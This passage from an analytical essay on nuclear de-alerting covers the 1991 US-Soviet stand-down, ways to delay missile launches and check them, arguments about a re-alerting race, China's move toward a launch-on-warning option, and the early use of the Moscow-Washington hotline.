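On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered all American strategic bombers off alert immediately. Until then, some had been kept loaded and ready to take off within fifteen minutes. Crews moved the bombers' nuclear weapons into storage. Bush also took 450 Minuteman II missiles and the older Poseidon submarines off alert, and removed short-range nuclear weapons from ships.

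*De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), a critique from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes how crews took the Minuteman IIs off alert. They removed the panels that enabled a launch from the control centers and installed safety switches at the silos over a few days. Removing the missiles and demolishing the silos took much longer, until the end of 1997.

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded on October 5 by announcing that Soviet bombers would also stay off alert, with their weapons in depots, and that crews would separate the warheads from air-defense missiles. Russian submarine patrols fell sharply over the next decade too, though a shortage of money was a major cause.

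The two leaders could move this fast because they did not negotiate first. Bush thought talks "would only perpetuate these systems", according to *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

Ford considers the 1991 stand-down a weak precedent because most of the missiles and submarines involved were due for retirement, and each side still had plenty of others on alert. It showed that crews can take weapons off alert, which was already accepted, but not how two rivals would behave in a crisis if they planned to keep their weapons for decades and had none ready to fire.

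Kristensen and McKinzie reply that governments have also de-alerted weapons they meant to keep. NATO's nuclear-capable fighter-bombers in Europe went from minutes' notice to weeks' notice in 1995, and to months' notice in 2002. They also point out that officials have sometimes de-alerted weapons despite their own warnings about re-alerting. In 1989 General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that loading nuclear weapons onto ships during a crisis could send an exaggerated signal, but two years later he had the weapons taken off the ships. However, none of their examples includes a government trying to re-alert weapons in a crisis, which is when a race would start.

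Britain is a better precedent than the Minuteman IIs because it had no plans to retire its submarines. In 1998 it announced that its one submarine on patrol would need several days' notice to fire, instead of a few minutes'. But Britain could count on its American ally, and it refused to remove the warheads or stop the patrols.

### How to delay a launch

The simplest method uses a switch that every American silo already has. Maintenance crews "safe" a missile by turning a key to break the circuit that ignites its first stage, so the missile cannot launch while they work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) recommends safing all silo missiles and leaving them that way. The president could order this without a treaty. Crews would have to travel to every silo to undo it.

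Other methods are removing parts, blocking the silo lid or storing the warhead away from the missile. The table draws mainly on Blair, who supports several of these methods in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, and on Bailey and Barish, who oppose all of them.

| Method | Delay | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the safety switches in the silos | Half a day to several days for the whole force | Blair: to a modest degree. Bailey and Barish: virtually impossible |
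| Send submarines out without inverters, electronic devices fitted to the missile tubes | About a day | To a modest degree, according to Blair |
| Remove the target data | Minutes if the data are nearby, many hours if crews have to retarget the missiles | Hardly at all |
| Block the silo lids with heavy objects | Disputed, since explosives might clear them quickly | Cheaply, but a rival would learn little |
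| Store warheads in neighboring silos or submarine tubes | Days to weeks | Fairly well, with inspections |
| Store warheads in depots on land | Weeks to months | More easily than the others, but the count would have to be exact |

Estimates of how long it would take to reverse the safety switches vary widely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Method for Taking Nuclear Missiles Off Hair-Trigger Alert* estimates half a day to several days for 450 missiles, and Blair estimates about 24 hours. Ford writes of "a few more minutes". The estimates may differ partly because some are for one missile and others are for all of them. If crews worked through 450 silos at a steady pace over 24 hours, about 19 missiles would be ready after the first hour.

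Any of these delays except Ford's would be long enough to prevent a launch on a false warning, because real missiles would land before crews could finish the work. The longer delays matter more in a crisis that builds over days or weeks.

Storing warheads apart from their missiles would add the most time, but it could also make them easier to destroy. Blair's near-term plan spreads the warheads out so that an enemy would still have to attack hundreds of silos. Half of 450 silos would hold missiles without warheads, and the other half would hold the warheads. Eleven submarines would each carry eleven missiles and keep the warheads in eleven other tubes. A few depots would be a much easier target, so Blair would move the warheads there only after inspectors could account for every one and the other major nuclear powers had joined.

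Blair and the Livermore critics also disagree about theft. Blair thinks locked depots would protect warheads best. Bailey and Barish think a warhead is easier to steal or sabotage once it is off its missile, particularly if crews often move it for practice.

### The trouble with checking

Silo missiles are the easiest to verify, according to the Cooperative Monitoring Center's *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles*, a 1999 study from Sandia National Laboratories. They stay in one place, and a rival knows where to look. *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis*, another Sandia study (Edenburn and Trost, 2000), compared the cost and effectiveness of several ways to monitor the silo doors, although monitoring a door cannot show the position of a switch behind it.

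If warheads were removed from missiles and stored, inspectors could follow each one to the depot and confirm that it was still there, but they could not prove that the other side had no spare warheads hidden elsewhere. Bailey and Barish add that inspectors would have to be present all the time, and that in a crisis their hosts would probably treat them as enemy agents and restrict their access.

Ford argues that good verification also causes trouble, because each side can see the other re-alerting and the first move quickly sets off a response. Without it, each side has a reason to cheat by secretly keeping some missiles ready. He thinks the worst case is that both sides cheat and each believes the other has not, since one might then attack, mistakenly expecting no immediate reply.

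This is a problem for any plan to de-alert everything. It matters less for the safety switches on American silos, which would prevent a mistaken American launch whether or not Russia could check them. The switches would still give the American president extra time, though they would do little to reassure Russia's leaders.

### Why submarines are the hard case

If a submarine's crew leaves on shore a part needed to launch its missiles, the submarine has to return to port for it, where an enemy could destroy the submarine even with conventional weapons. If the part stays on board, Bailey and Barish think the crew could reinstall it with little delay. A rival would have no good way to check whether the part was installed.

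Blair proposes a compromise in which submarines would stay hidden but leave the inverters off their missile tubes, so that they would need about a day to get ready to launch. His longer-term plan also keeps the warheads on board, but in separate tubes, and moving them to the missiles would take days or weeks. Ford objects that Blair's plan would force submarines to return to port to collect warheads, but this objection applies more to storing warheads in depots than to keeping them in separate tubes.

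The navy could also keep submarines at sea but not ready to fire, a condition called modified alert. Bailey and Barish say that this would require a complete redesign of the command system, and that crews would make more mistakes because they would get less practice at going on alert. The need for a complete redesign looks overstated, because the command system already handles submarines in both conditions. Kristensen and McKinzie report that in 2012 only four or five of the eight to ten American missile submarines at sea were on alert, and the others could have joined them within a few days.

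Withholding the launch codes from submarine crews would be riskier. Radio signals that reach deep water carry very little information, so sending the codes could take a long time. If an attack had damaged the transmitters, crews might have to come closer to the surface to receive the codes.

The United States and Russia would also find it hard to agree on equal launch delays. The United States relies heavily on submarines, while in 2012 Russia had more than 85% of its alert warheads on land-based missiles. A rule that sent submarines back to port would therefore hurt the United States more, and a rule about silos would hurt Russia more. Ford quotes a Russian view that equal delays, with matching controls, are "an almost insoluble task".

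Giving a president more time after a warning may not require solving this problem, because the pressure to fire comes mainly from the silo missiles. But a president could still order a submarine strike by mistake, and in 2012 the submarines on alert could launch within fifteen minutes of an order.

### Red and Blue race to get ready

The main objection to de-alerting is that it could lead to a re-alerting race. Kristensen and McKinzie test this with two imaginary countries, Red and Blue:

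1. Each country has ten missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile, and no other nuclear weapons. All the missiles are off alert.
2. A crisis begins, and both countries hurry to make their missiles ready. Blue is ready first.
3. Blue fires two missiles, which carry enough warheads to aim two at each of Red's silos.
4. Each silo has a 5% chance of surviving. The chance that Blue destroys all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.
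5. Red therefore has a 40% chance of keeping at least one missile, and could use its ten warheads against ten of Blue's cities.
6. Blue still has 80 warheads and could destroy Red's cities in return.

The paper uses this example because it looks so dangerous, and concludes that attacking would still be too risky for Blue. No sensible leader would accept a 40% chance of losing ten cities for a temporary advantage.

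The 40% depends on some generous assumptions. Red's surviving missile is useful only if Red can finish preparing it and someone is alive to order the launch. Blue could strike again in that time. Blue could also fire four missiles at the start instead of two. If the second pair of warheads aimed at each silo were as effective as the first and worked independently of it, a silo's chance of surviving would drop to 0.25%. Red's chance of keeping any missile would then be about 2.5%, and Blue would still have 60 warheads. The 2.5% is probably too low because real warheads can fail for shared reasons, but Blue's leaders might still see that figure in a briefing.

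Blue's leaders would also compare attacking with what they expected to happen if they waited. Ford makes this point with Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Japanese leaders knew they might lose the war, but they thought the alternative was certain defeat through economic strangulation. If Blue's leaders were convinced that Red would attack as soon as its missiles were ready, they might prefer to attack first and accept a 40% chance of retaliation.

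Kristensen and McKinzie answer that countries can build forces that do not create this temptation. Suppose each of the ten missiles in the example carries one warhead instead of ten. Blue still needs two warheads for each silo, so it can attack only five silos even if it fires everything. Red would have at least five missiles left and Blue would have none, so Blue would gain nothing by being ready first.

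### The same test with real forces

Kristensen and McKinzie also asked what would have happened in 2012 if the United States and Russia had taken all their strategic weapons off alert and one country had then secretly put weapons back on alert and attacked.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on alert in 2012 | 921 | 893 |
| Silo warheads likely to survive a surprise attack if everything was off alert | 88 | 37 |
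| Warheads on alert after a limited first step | 660 | 700 |

Using a Defense Department computer model, they estimated that the 37 Russian warheads could immediately cause more than 115 million casualties if each had a yield of 300 kilotons and hit an American city. They concluded that a surprise attack would still be suicidal.

This is more convincing than the Red and Blue example because the attacker would have to destroy hundreds of silos instead of ten. But after a nuclear attack, the crews of the surviving Russian missiles would still have to make them ready with whatever communications were left, so a Russian general who had to rely on those missiles might not be reassured.

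The last row of the table shows a more cautious plan. The United States would take most of its silo missiles off alert, and Russia would do the same with a group of older missiles it was about to retire. Inspectors would check that the warheads were in central storage. Each side would still have hundreds of warheads on alert, so neither could disarm the other by returning its missiles to alert first. The plan would give both countries practice at verification, but a president would have no more time to decide while other silo missiles stayed on alert.

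### Three months or three hours

Even if a race did happen, Kristensen and McKinzie think a slow one would be safer. They write that a three-month race would be "much preferable" to the three-hour race they think could happen with today's forces. The slower race would give leaders time to talk and to find out what the other side was doing.

How soon one side could attack matters more than how long the race lasts. In the example with Red and Blue, the attacker needs only two of its ten missiles. If crews readied them at a steady pace, Blue would have two after 18 days of a three-month race, or after 36 minutes of a three-hour one. The slow race would give leaders 18 days rather than three months, but that is still much better than 36 minutes, and longer than the time between Kennedy learning about the missiles in Cuba and Khrushchev agreeing to remove them.

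The comparison also works only for some kinds of de-alerting. Putting warheads stored in depots back on missiles might take months, but resetting safety switches would take a few days at most.

Kristensen and McKinzie add that the United States and Russia already plan to race to ready more nuclear weapons in a serious crisis. They would load bombers, send more submarines to sea and perhaps add warheads to their missiles, as the United States did with bombers and submarines in 1962. Blair agrees, and thinks that well-designed de-alerted forces would be less prone to a race than today's. The present plans are alarming, but a country that falls behind today still has hundreds of missiles ready to fire, so its rival gains much less by finishing first than it would if both countries had taken their missiles off alert.

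### The case against de-alerting

Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to work with Russia to take nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert". His administration decided against it in the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy. It concluded that an adversary might have an incentive to attack before the United States had finished putting its weapons back on alert. The administration also kept a reserve of warheads for loading onto missiles and bombers in a crisis, which Kristensen and McKinzie consider inconsistent with that reasoning.

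The Livermore critique, by Bailey and Barish, had made a similar argument twelve years earlier. It was partly a response to *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997), a Scientific American article that called for an end to keeping missiles constantly ready to fire. Bailey and Barish objected that most of the article's proposals amounted to retiring early the weapons that a future treaty might eliminate. They also thought that existing safeguards were good enough, and saw the Russian response to the Norwegian rocket in 1995 as a sign that Russia's warning system worked.

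Kristensen and McKinzie are not quite fair when they complain that Bailey and Barish, of Livermore, seem to assume that the United States would de-alert alone. Bailey and Barish also consider a rival that agrees to de-alert and then cheats, either by hiding weapons or by preparing to re-alert very quickly.

Opponents of de-alerting have two almost opposite worries about how leaders would behave. Bailey and Barish expect that an American president would hesitate to re-alert, because it would look like preparation for an attack, and that the delay would leave the country exposed. Ford expects leaders to re-alert too soon, for fear that the rival would finish first. The British government raised the same concern in 1998, when it warned that removing warheads could lead to "earlier and hastier decision making". A president could well feel both pressures at once, because the safer choice would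 depend on whether the rival had already started to re-alert.

Leaders would also lose some control over the signals they send. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, the United States deliberately raised its nuclear alert level to warn the Soviet Union not to intervene. Ford argues that with de-alerted forces, a president might have to take the same kind of step just to keep up, even when no one wanted to send a signal.

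Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official (not the Kenneth Payne who ran the tournament between AI models), went further and told Congress in 2012 that the silo missile force gives a president the most time "because it is prompt". Promptness does give the president more time if the missile must be fired at a particular moment. If it takes five minutes to launch, the president can wait until almost the last moment before ordering a strike, but if it takes a day, preparations have to start a day earlier. Retaliation from submarines has no such deadline, and a silo missile has one mainly because an enemy might destroy it.

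It is hard to say how serious the danger of a race is. Kristensen and McKinzie reviewed many studies and found that almost none analyzed the crises that opponents warn about. Any that did were secret. In their own examples, which are a useful start, they calculate what a first strike could destroy, but not how frightened leaders would interpret a satellite photograph of crews opening a silo.

### Keeping some weapons safe, and leaving the silos alone

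The simplest way to avoid a dangerous race to re-alert missiles is to make sure that winning it would not help. The EastWest Institute's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (2009), a report on a seminar with Russian and American experts, recommends survivable forces for this reason, along with dialogue and measures to build trust. If enough submarines are at sea, a country that re-alerts its silo missiles first still cannot prevent retaliation. A 2012 Defense Department report, which Kristensen and McKinzie obtained, concluded that even a Russian strike aimed at American leaders could not eliminate the United States' ability to retaliate.

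Some submarines could stay ready to fire as a safeguard. Blair has similarly argued that a few forces already on alert could steady a crisis while others were getting ready. Keeping some submarines ready would reduce the pressure to put other missiles back on alert, but the president could still use those submarines within minutes. Kristensen and McKinzie think even the submarines would not need to be on alert, as long as enough of them were at sea and secure. Taking them off alert would better protect against a hasty decision by the president, but crews would have to be able to get ready after an attack.

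The United States could also decide never to re-alert its silo missiles, even if Russia re-alerted its own. Kristensen and McKinzie do not propose this rule, but it follows from their argument that silo missiles do not need to be on alert while the submarines are secure. It would prevent a race to re-alert. A president might find this rule hard to keep in a crisis, with generals and members of Congress asking why 400 missiles were off alert. Taxpayers might also ask why the country was paying for them. Senator Bob Smith made a related point when he said that de-alerting should count as "a permanent act of disarmament".

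Russia could not easily follow the same rule. It keeps fewer submarines at sea and depends more on land-based missiles. Some of these are mobile and harder to destroy once they leave their garages, but moving them into the forest during a crisis would look like preparation for war.

Two former heads of US Strategic Command have supported de-alerting since leaving the job. One of them, General Eugene Habiger, visited Russian nuclear storage sites in 1998 and called their security "excellent". Bailey and Barish cited his assessment as evidence that de-alerting was unnecessary, but Habiger later called for "aggressive de-alerting actions".

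### Different levels of readiness

A country can choose a level of readiness between having everything ready and having nothing ready. The EastWest Institute describes four levels of alert. One of the examples here is a proposal, and the others come from forces between 2009 and 2012.

| Level | Time needed to fire | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High alert | Minutes | American silo missiles and submarines on alert |
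| Medium alert | Hours | Proposed: silo missiles with the safety switches turned |
| Low alert | Several days | American bombers, and the British submarine on patrol |
| De-alerted | Weeks or longer | NATO fighter-bombers in Europe |

American forces were already kept at different levels of readiness, but this did little to help a president during a missile attack because the silo missiles, which are the easiest to destroy, were among the quickest to fire. A posture designed to add decision time would instead make submarines the most ready, have silo missiles need hours or days to launch, and keep reserve warheads in storage.

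Taking silo missiles off alert while keeping submarines ready would remove most of the pressure to act on a warning, without making the whole deterrent depend on a race to put missiles back on alert. The United States could no longer launch its silo missiles before they were hit, so this would weaken deterrence about as much as giving up launch on warning would. It would help less in a regional war, where a president could use the ready submarines at any time and may be under pressure for other reasons.

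### After New START

Neither the United States nor Russia has taken its remaining silo missiles off alert. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in 2012 that about 1,940 warheads worldwide were ready for use on short notice. The latest yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute puts the number at 2,100 to 2,200. The two estimates may use different methods, but they show no sign of de-alerting.

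The end of New START makes the more ambitious plans harder, because the United States and Russia would have to rebuild inspections before they could check whether warheads were in storage. Kristensen and McKinzie suggested a process that could begin without a treaty. The presidents would first make statements and exchange technical information, then take a few weapons off alert and learn how to monitor them. A treaty covering all strategic forces would come last. The process could still work in principle, but it needs far more cooperation than the two governments have shown recently.

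Adding warheads to missiles could also make a re-alerting race more dangerous. If the United States put three warheads on each silo missile, an attacker could destroy three warheads by using two, and both countries' forces would look more like those of Red and Blue. The number of warheads on each missile is therefore a concern for anyone who wants to take all missiles off alert.

The safety switches are the most practical option left. Bailey and Barish argued in 1998 that acting alone would undermine negotiated arms control, but no treaty limits these weapons any longer. A president could order crews to safe the silo missiles while keeping submarines at sea, and could reverse the order if the submarines became easier to find. The order would not make Russia's leaders less likely to act on a false warning unless they believed the missiles had been safed and made their own missiles slower to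 launch too.

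## China: from stored warheads to a launch-on-warning option

For decades, China kept nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. This provides some actual experience of keeping missiles off alert, whereas most of the debate about de-alerting American and Russian missiles concerns crises that have never happened. China still stores most of its warheads separately, but since 2020 it has built hundreds of silos for missiles that can fire quickly, and the Pentagon thinks it is preparing an option to launch on warning.

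### How the storage system worked

China's leaders wanted a small nuclear force that could hit back. Zhou Enlai, the premier, said in 1957 that it "should not be large" (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*). The next year Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. A force meant to destroy a few cities in retaliation can do so days after an attack, as long as some of it survives. This suited China's pledge, made after its first nuclear test in 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first.

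Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, an estimate from the Federation of American Scientists, that most of the warheads are in regional depots and a hardened central store in the Qinling mountains. Each regional missile base has a special unit that looks after its warheads and would help move them to the missile brigades by road or rail. Blair worried that a few depots would make an easy target. China relied on mountains to protect its warheads and on tunnels spread over a huge area to hide its mobile launchers, so an enemy could not expect to destroy everything.

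Kristensen and colleagues list six stages between an ordinary day and a launch:

1. The missile force keeps up its day-to-day readiness.
2. Bases speed up their launch preparations and tighten security.
3. Bases, air defenses and ground crews go to full readiness.
4. Designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only once a formal order arrives.
5. A preparatory order sets the timing. Mobile launchers move to their launch sites, and silo crews do their final work.
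6. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that controls the armed forces, orders the launch.

*The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* (Cunningham, 2023) says that members of the commission and of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership, must agree before China puts its nuclear weapons on alert or launches them. Keeping warheads in storage also gave the party physical control, since a disloyal missile commander would have had no warheads to fire. That control still matters to Xi Jinping, who has removed a series of missile force commanders in corruption investigations. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that he would hand warheads to the military in normal times.

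Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security estimates that storing warheads separately from missiles delayed retaliation by hours, or possibly days. That was long enough to rule out a launch on a false alarm.

The system was less reassuring over the course of a crisis. In an April 2026 report to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China described its normal alert level as "moderate" and said it would raise the level under a nuclear threat, partly to deter the enemy. Moving warheads out of the mountains would therefore be both a precaution and a signal. An American president might think China was preparing to attack, which is how opponents of de-alerting expect a re-alerting race to begin.

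### What is visible and what the Pentagon infers

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), its newest assessment, describes China as working toward an "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese military's term for a form of launch on warning. Anyone with satellite photographs can see some of the evidence, but some depends on intelligence that the Pentagon has not published.

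| Development | What outsiders can check | What the Pentagon reports or infers |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | Photographs show 320 new silos for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields | The loaded silos are very likely meant for an early warning counterstrike |
| Missiles in the silos | Photographs show no widespread loading | China has probably loaded more than 100 |
| Satellites | China has launched satellites that it says are for communications | They probably carry infrared sensors that detect missile launches |
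| Radars | Analysts have located large radars at several sites | The radars can probably confirm a satellite's warning |
| Launch practice | China fired an unarmed missile into the Pacific in September 2024 | That December it fired several long-range missiles in quick succession, as a counterstrike would require |

The most important dispute is over how many missiles China has loaded. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and didn't find widespread loading, though they accept that crews could have loaded missiles unseen. Even a loaded missile may have no warhead. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 Chinese warheads were on missiles in January 2026, or 5% to 6% of an arsenal of roughly 620.

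Kristensen and colleagues' estimate of 620 warheads does not independently confirm the Pentagon's estimate, which is in the low 600s. From the forces they can see, they can reach the Pentagon's number only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos. They assume that China has made many of these warheads for missiles it is still deploying.

Some of the silos may also not have worked. US intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some with lids that would not open properly. That spring, camouflage covers appeared over more than 30 silos in one field, probably to hide repairs.

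China said very little about the silo fields for years. In July 2026, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Cartas de triunfo estratégicas* (2026), it acknowledged expanding its nuclear missile infrastructure and said the sites were built to withstand an attack and support a counterattack. That description would fit either a force that launches on warning or one that waits for incoming warheads to land before it launches.

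### Has the policy changed?

Analysts broadly agree about China's equipment but disagree about its policy. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for a Pentagon agency, find that China has the sensors it needs for a basic launch-on-warning posture, some forces ready to fire at short notice, and a command system that can pass on a decision quickly. But they do not think it has adopted that posture. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that China is probably adopting it now. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that China may instead want to be able to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis, without necessarily firing on a warning.

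Chinese military texts show that officers have considered launching on warning for more than a decade. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Academy of Military Science, stated that China could launch after "truly ascertaining" that enemy nuclear missiles were on the way. The 2020 edition left this out but called for keeping missiles on fairly high alert. Cheng reads the omission as a sign that China wants to be ready without committing itself to firing before impact. A more mundane explanation is that the two books had different authors, since the 2020 edition came from the National Defense University's press. A 2015 government white paper said that China would improve its early warning, but China has never announced a policy of launching on warning.

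An exercise in November 2021 offers more direct evidence of what crews practice. Commanders told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual response was to evacuate, but the battalion commander ordered an immediate launch. It is unclear from the Chinese account whether the unit's missiles were nuclear.

Chinese officials and officers have also disagreed about whether launching on warning would break the no-first-use pledge. The 2013 textbook argued that it would not, because the enemy would already have fired. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, took the opposite view in 2019 and called on every nuclear power to give up the practice. Fu had the better argument, because the textbook's reasoning works only if the warning is correct. If the warning were false, China would start a nuclear war while believing it was keeping its pledge.

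### From days to minutes

According to the Pentagon, China's satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three or four minutes. If the missile takes half an hour to arrive, about 26 minutes would remain to confirm the attack by radar, gather the leaders and launch China's own missiles. Kristensen estimates that Chinese leaders would have only "a couple of minutes" to deliberate.

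When China kept its warheads in storage, a committee had time to meet. With a launch-on-warning option, Xi might have to decide alone, or let commanders launch if they could not reach him. Cheng thinks Xi would resist giving them that authority because he does not trust the missile force enough. China could also build this option and still plan to wait, as US policy permits, though American officers came to expect a quick decision anyway.

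False alarms would matter much more than before. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China, unlike the United States, probably does not require confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor. Chinese researchers are trying to merge satellite and radar data into a single assessment, often with machine learning. Merging can correct for errors in any one sensor, but an officer who sees only the merged result may be unable to tell whether the radar data matched the satellite data or the software had discounted the radar data. In 1980, American officers caught a false alarm by comparing the two.

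This evidence is indirect, because Richter and Tom infer China's priorities from technical journals, and engineers who write about data fusion do not set the rules for nuclear launch. Other evidence suggests the same priorities. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical papers on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, and the director of a missile force research office has since won praise for removing security steps that slowed command. But an expert writing in the military's newspaper in 2021 cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation.

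### Why give up the time?

Cunningham warned in 2023 that nobody outside China knew why it was expanding its arsenal so quickly. Chinese writers do give reasons, but Cheng cautions that their work may not reflect what Xi thinks.

The best-supported reason is fear that too few missiles would survive an American attack. Zhang, who works from Chinese-language sources, argues that China has always built its force against whichever country it considered its main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could hit Soviet cities. It had almost no ability to strike the United States, then close to an ally. In the years after 2011, Chinese leaders began to treat the United States as the chief threat, and the old force no longer looked adequate.

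American conventional weapons add to this fear, because a president might be more willing to use them than nuclear weapons against Chinese missiles. The new silo fields are beyond the reach of US conventional cruise missiles. Missile defense makes the problem worse because it could intercept the missiles that survive a first strike. Better surveillance threatens the mobile launchers, which depend on hiding. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies in which military researchers worried that American AI could help find and strike the missiles.

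Researchers at the missile force's engineering university argue more directly for speed. They say an early warning counterstrike would strengthen deterrence and spare China the "passive situation" of responding only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, disagrees at least in part. He wrote in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers all raised their readiness.

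Ambition and money probably contributed too. In a December 2012 speech reported by The Japan Times (2024), Xi told the missile force's generals that the force was a "pillar of our status as a great power" and that they should prepare for "military intervention by a powerful enemy". The Pentagon thinks China now wants its nuclear weapons to discourage the United States from joining a conventional war over Taiwan. Chinese military textbooks have dropped earlier references to limits on the size of the force. China can also point to the United States and Russia, which have kept silo missiles ready to launch on warning for decades and insist that this is stabilizing.

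These reasons better explain why China would want more missiles than why it would want to fire them sooner. An attacker aiming two warheads at each of 320 silos would need 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States has deployed. Even if many silos were empty, the attacker would have to target them all unless it could tell which ones held missiles. China could therefore have built the silos, kept its mobile launchers and submarines, and planned to ride out an attack. Kristensen and colleagues make the related point that a larger arsenal could leave Chinese leaders less worried about losing it and less likely to overreact.

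By putting so many missiles in silos, China has given itself a reason to launch quickly, because an attack could destroy missiles in fixed places before they are fired. The same problem led American planners toward a launch-on-warning option in the 1970s.

### Decades without an attack

China stored its warheads for decades, including years of open hostility with the Soviet Union, and nobody attacked its nuclear forces. Opponents of de-alerting argue that a country with no missiles ready to fire tempts its enemies to strike first, but China's history is evidence that such a posture does not quickly invite attack.

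China's experience with stored warheads does not prove that the posture would be safe for the United States or Russia. China was on good terms with one superpower for much of that period, so few countries had a motive to attack it. It also lacked the sensors to launch on warning, so it gave up less by storing warheads than a country with those sensors would. And China's rivals kept their own missiles on alert throughout, so its experience provides little evidence about two de-alerted powers racing each other.

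The change of mind also suggests that Chinese leaders accepted slow retaliation while they believed enough missiles would survive, and wanted faster options when they stopped believing it. Their fears may be exaggerated, but American promises are unlikely to settle them. Zhang expects the size of the buildup to depend heavily on which missile defenses and weapons for striking Chinese missiles the United States builds. If so, a shield like Golden Dome could leave Chinese leaders less time to judge a warning, and Americans would suffer the consequences of any mistakes.

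### India's stored warheads

India adopted a similar arrangement. Its 2003 doctrine promises not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a chemical or biological attack, and leaves the decision to a political council led by the prime minister. For years India was widely believed to store its warheads apart from its missiles. Newer missiles come sealed in canisters, which makes it harder to add a warhead at the last minute, and a submarine on a deterrent patrol has to carry its warheads with it.

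India may therefore be moving away from separate storage without moving toward launch on warning. Missiles on an armed submarine can be fired much sooner than missiles whose warheads are in a depot, but the crew has no need to fire before an attack lands as long as the submarine stays hidden. The silo fields are the part of China's buildup that brings back the pressure to launch before an attack lands.

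## Hotlines and notices of missile launches

In slower crises, leaders often need information that only the other side has, such as why a fleet has changed course or whether a missile launch was a test. Hotlines let leaders or commanders ask each other directly, and states use launch notices to tell a rival about a missile before it flies. But a Chinese leader with two minutes to judge a warning would have no time to telephone Washington.

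### Why the first hotline carried text

In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other through diplomatic channels, and some of their messages took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes Kennedy's advisers guessing at Moscow's intentions from Khrushchev's contradictory letters. On October 27, Khrushchev broadcast a reply on Radio Moscow instead of waiting for diplomats to deliver it, according to *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020).

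In 1958, Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between nuclear rivals, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of Parade magazine, suggested to American officials that Washington and Moscow set up a direct line. The two governments exchanged proposals in the spring of 1962, but the talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis made the need obvious. They signed an agreement on June 20, 1963, and the line opened on August 30.

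Dean Rusk had wanted the hotline to be a telephone. The negotiators chose teletype machines, which print typed messages sent over a wire, because a leader on a call might lose his temper, phrase something badly or depend on a hurried interpreter. The American machines were in the Pentagon, and the red telephone on the president's desk is a myth. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* puts the transmission time at a few minutes. The hotline therefore let the capitals communicate faster without pressing anyone to answer immediately.

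### Twenty messages in six days

The leaders first used the line in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union had armed the Arab states, and the United States supported Israel. Premier Aleksei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages between June 5 and June 10. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) covers the exchange day by day.

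The hotline's clearest success came on June 8, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in the Mediterranean. American carrier aircraft took off to investigate, and Soviet observers could have thought they were joining the war. Kosygin first learned of the attack from Johnson over the hotline. He passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

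Johnson had also used the line two days earlier to complain about Soviet press reports that American planes were fighting for Israel. He told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". American diplomats had already made this complaint with little effect, but this time Moscow checked with the crews of its ships in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American planes take part. The accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had privately dropped.

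The hotline was less helpful at other times. The leaders did not use it in the three weeks before the war, when they might still have prevented the conflict. Kosygin's opening message on June 5 was so vague that Simon and Simon suspect Soviet officials drafted it before the fighting began, to give their Arab allies more time. The evidence is circumstantial, mostly the message's wording and timing.

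On June 10 Kosygin threatened to take action, "including military," if Israel did not stop. Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria but made no threat in return over the hotline. He told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a cease-fire. After six messages in little more than three hours, the danger passed. Miller points out that by then Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop anyway.

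The hotline's speed also caused problems. On June 6 the leaders stated their positions faster than Soviet diplomats at the United Nations could get instructions, and a deputy foreign minister finally called New York on an open telephone line. On June 10 a KGB officer was supposed to find out over lunch how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened. The leaders finished their exchange before the lunch, and if the exchange had gone badly, Moscow might have acted without the officer's answer.

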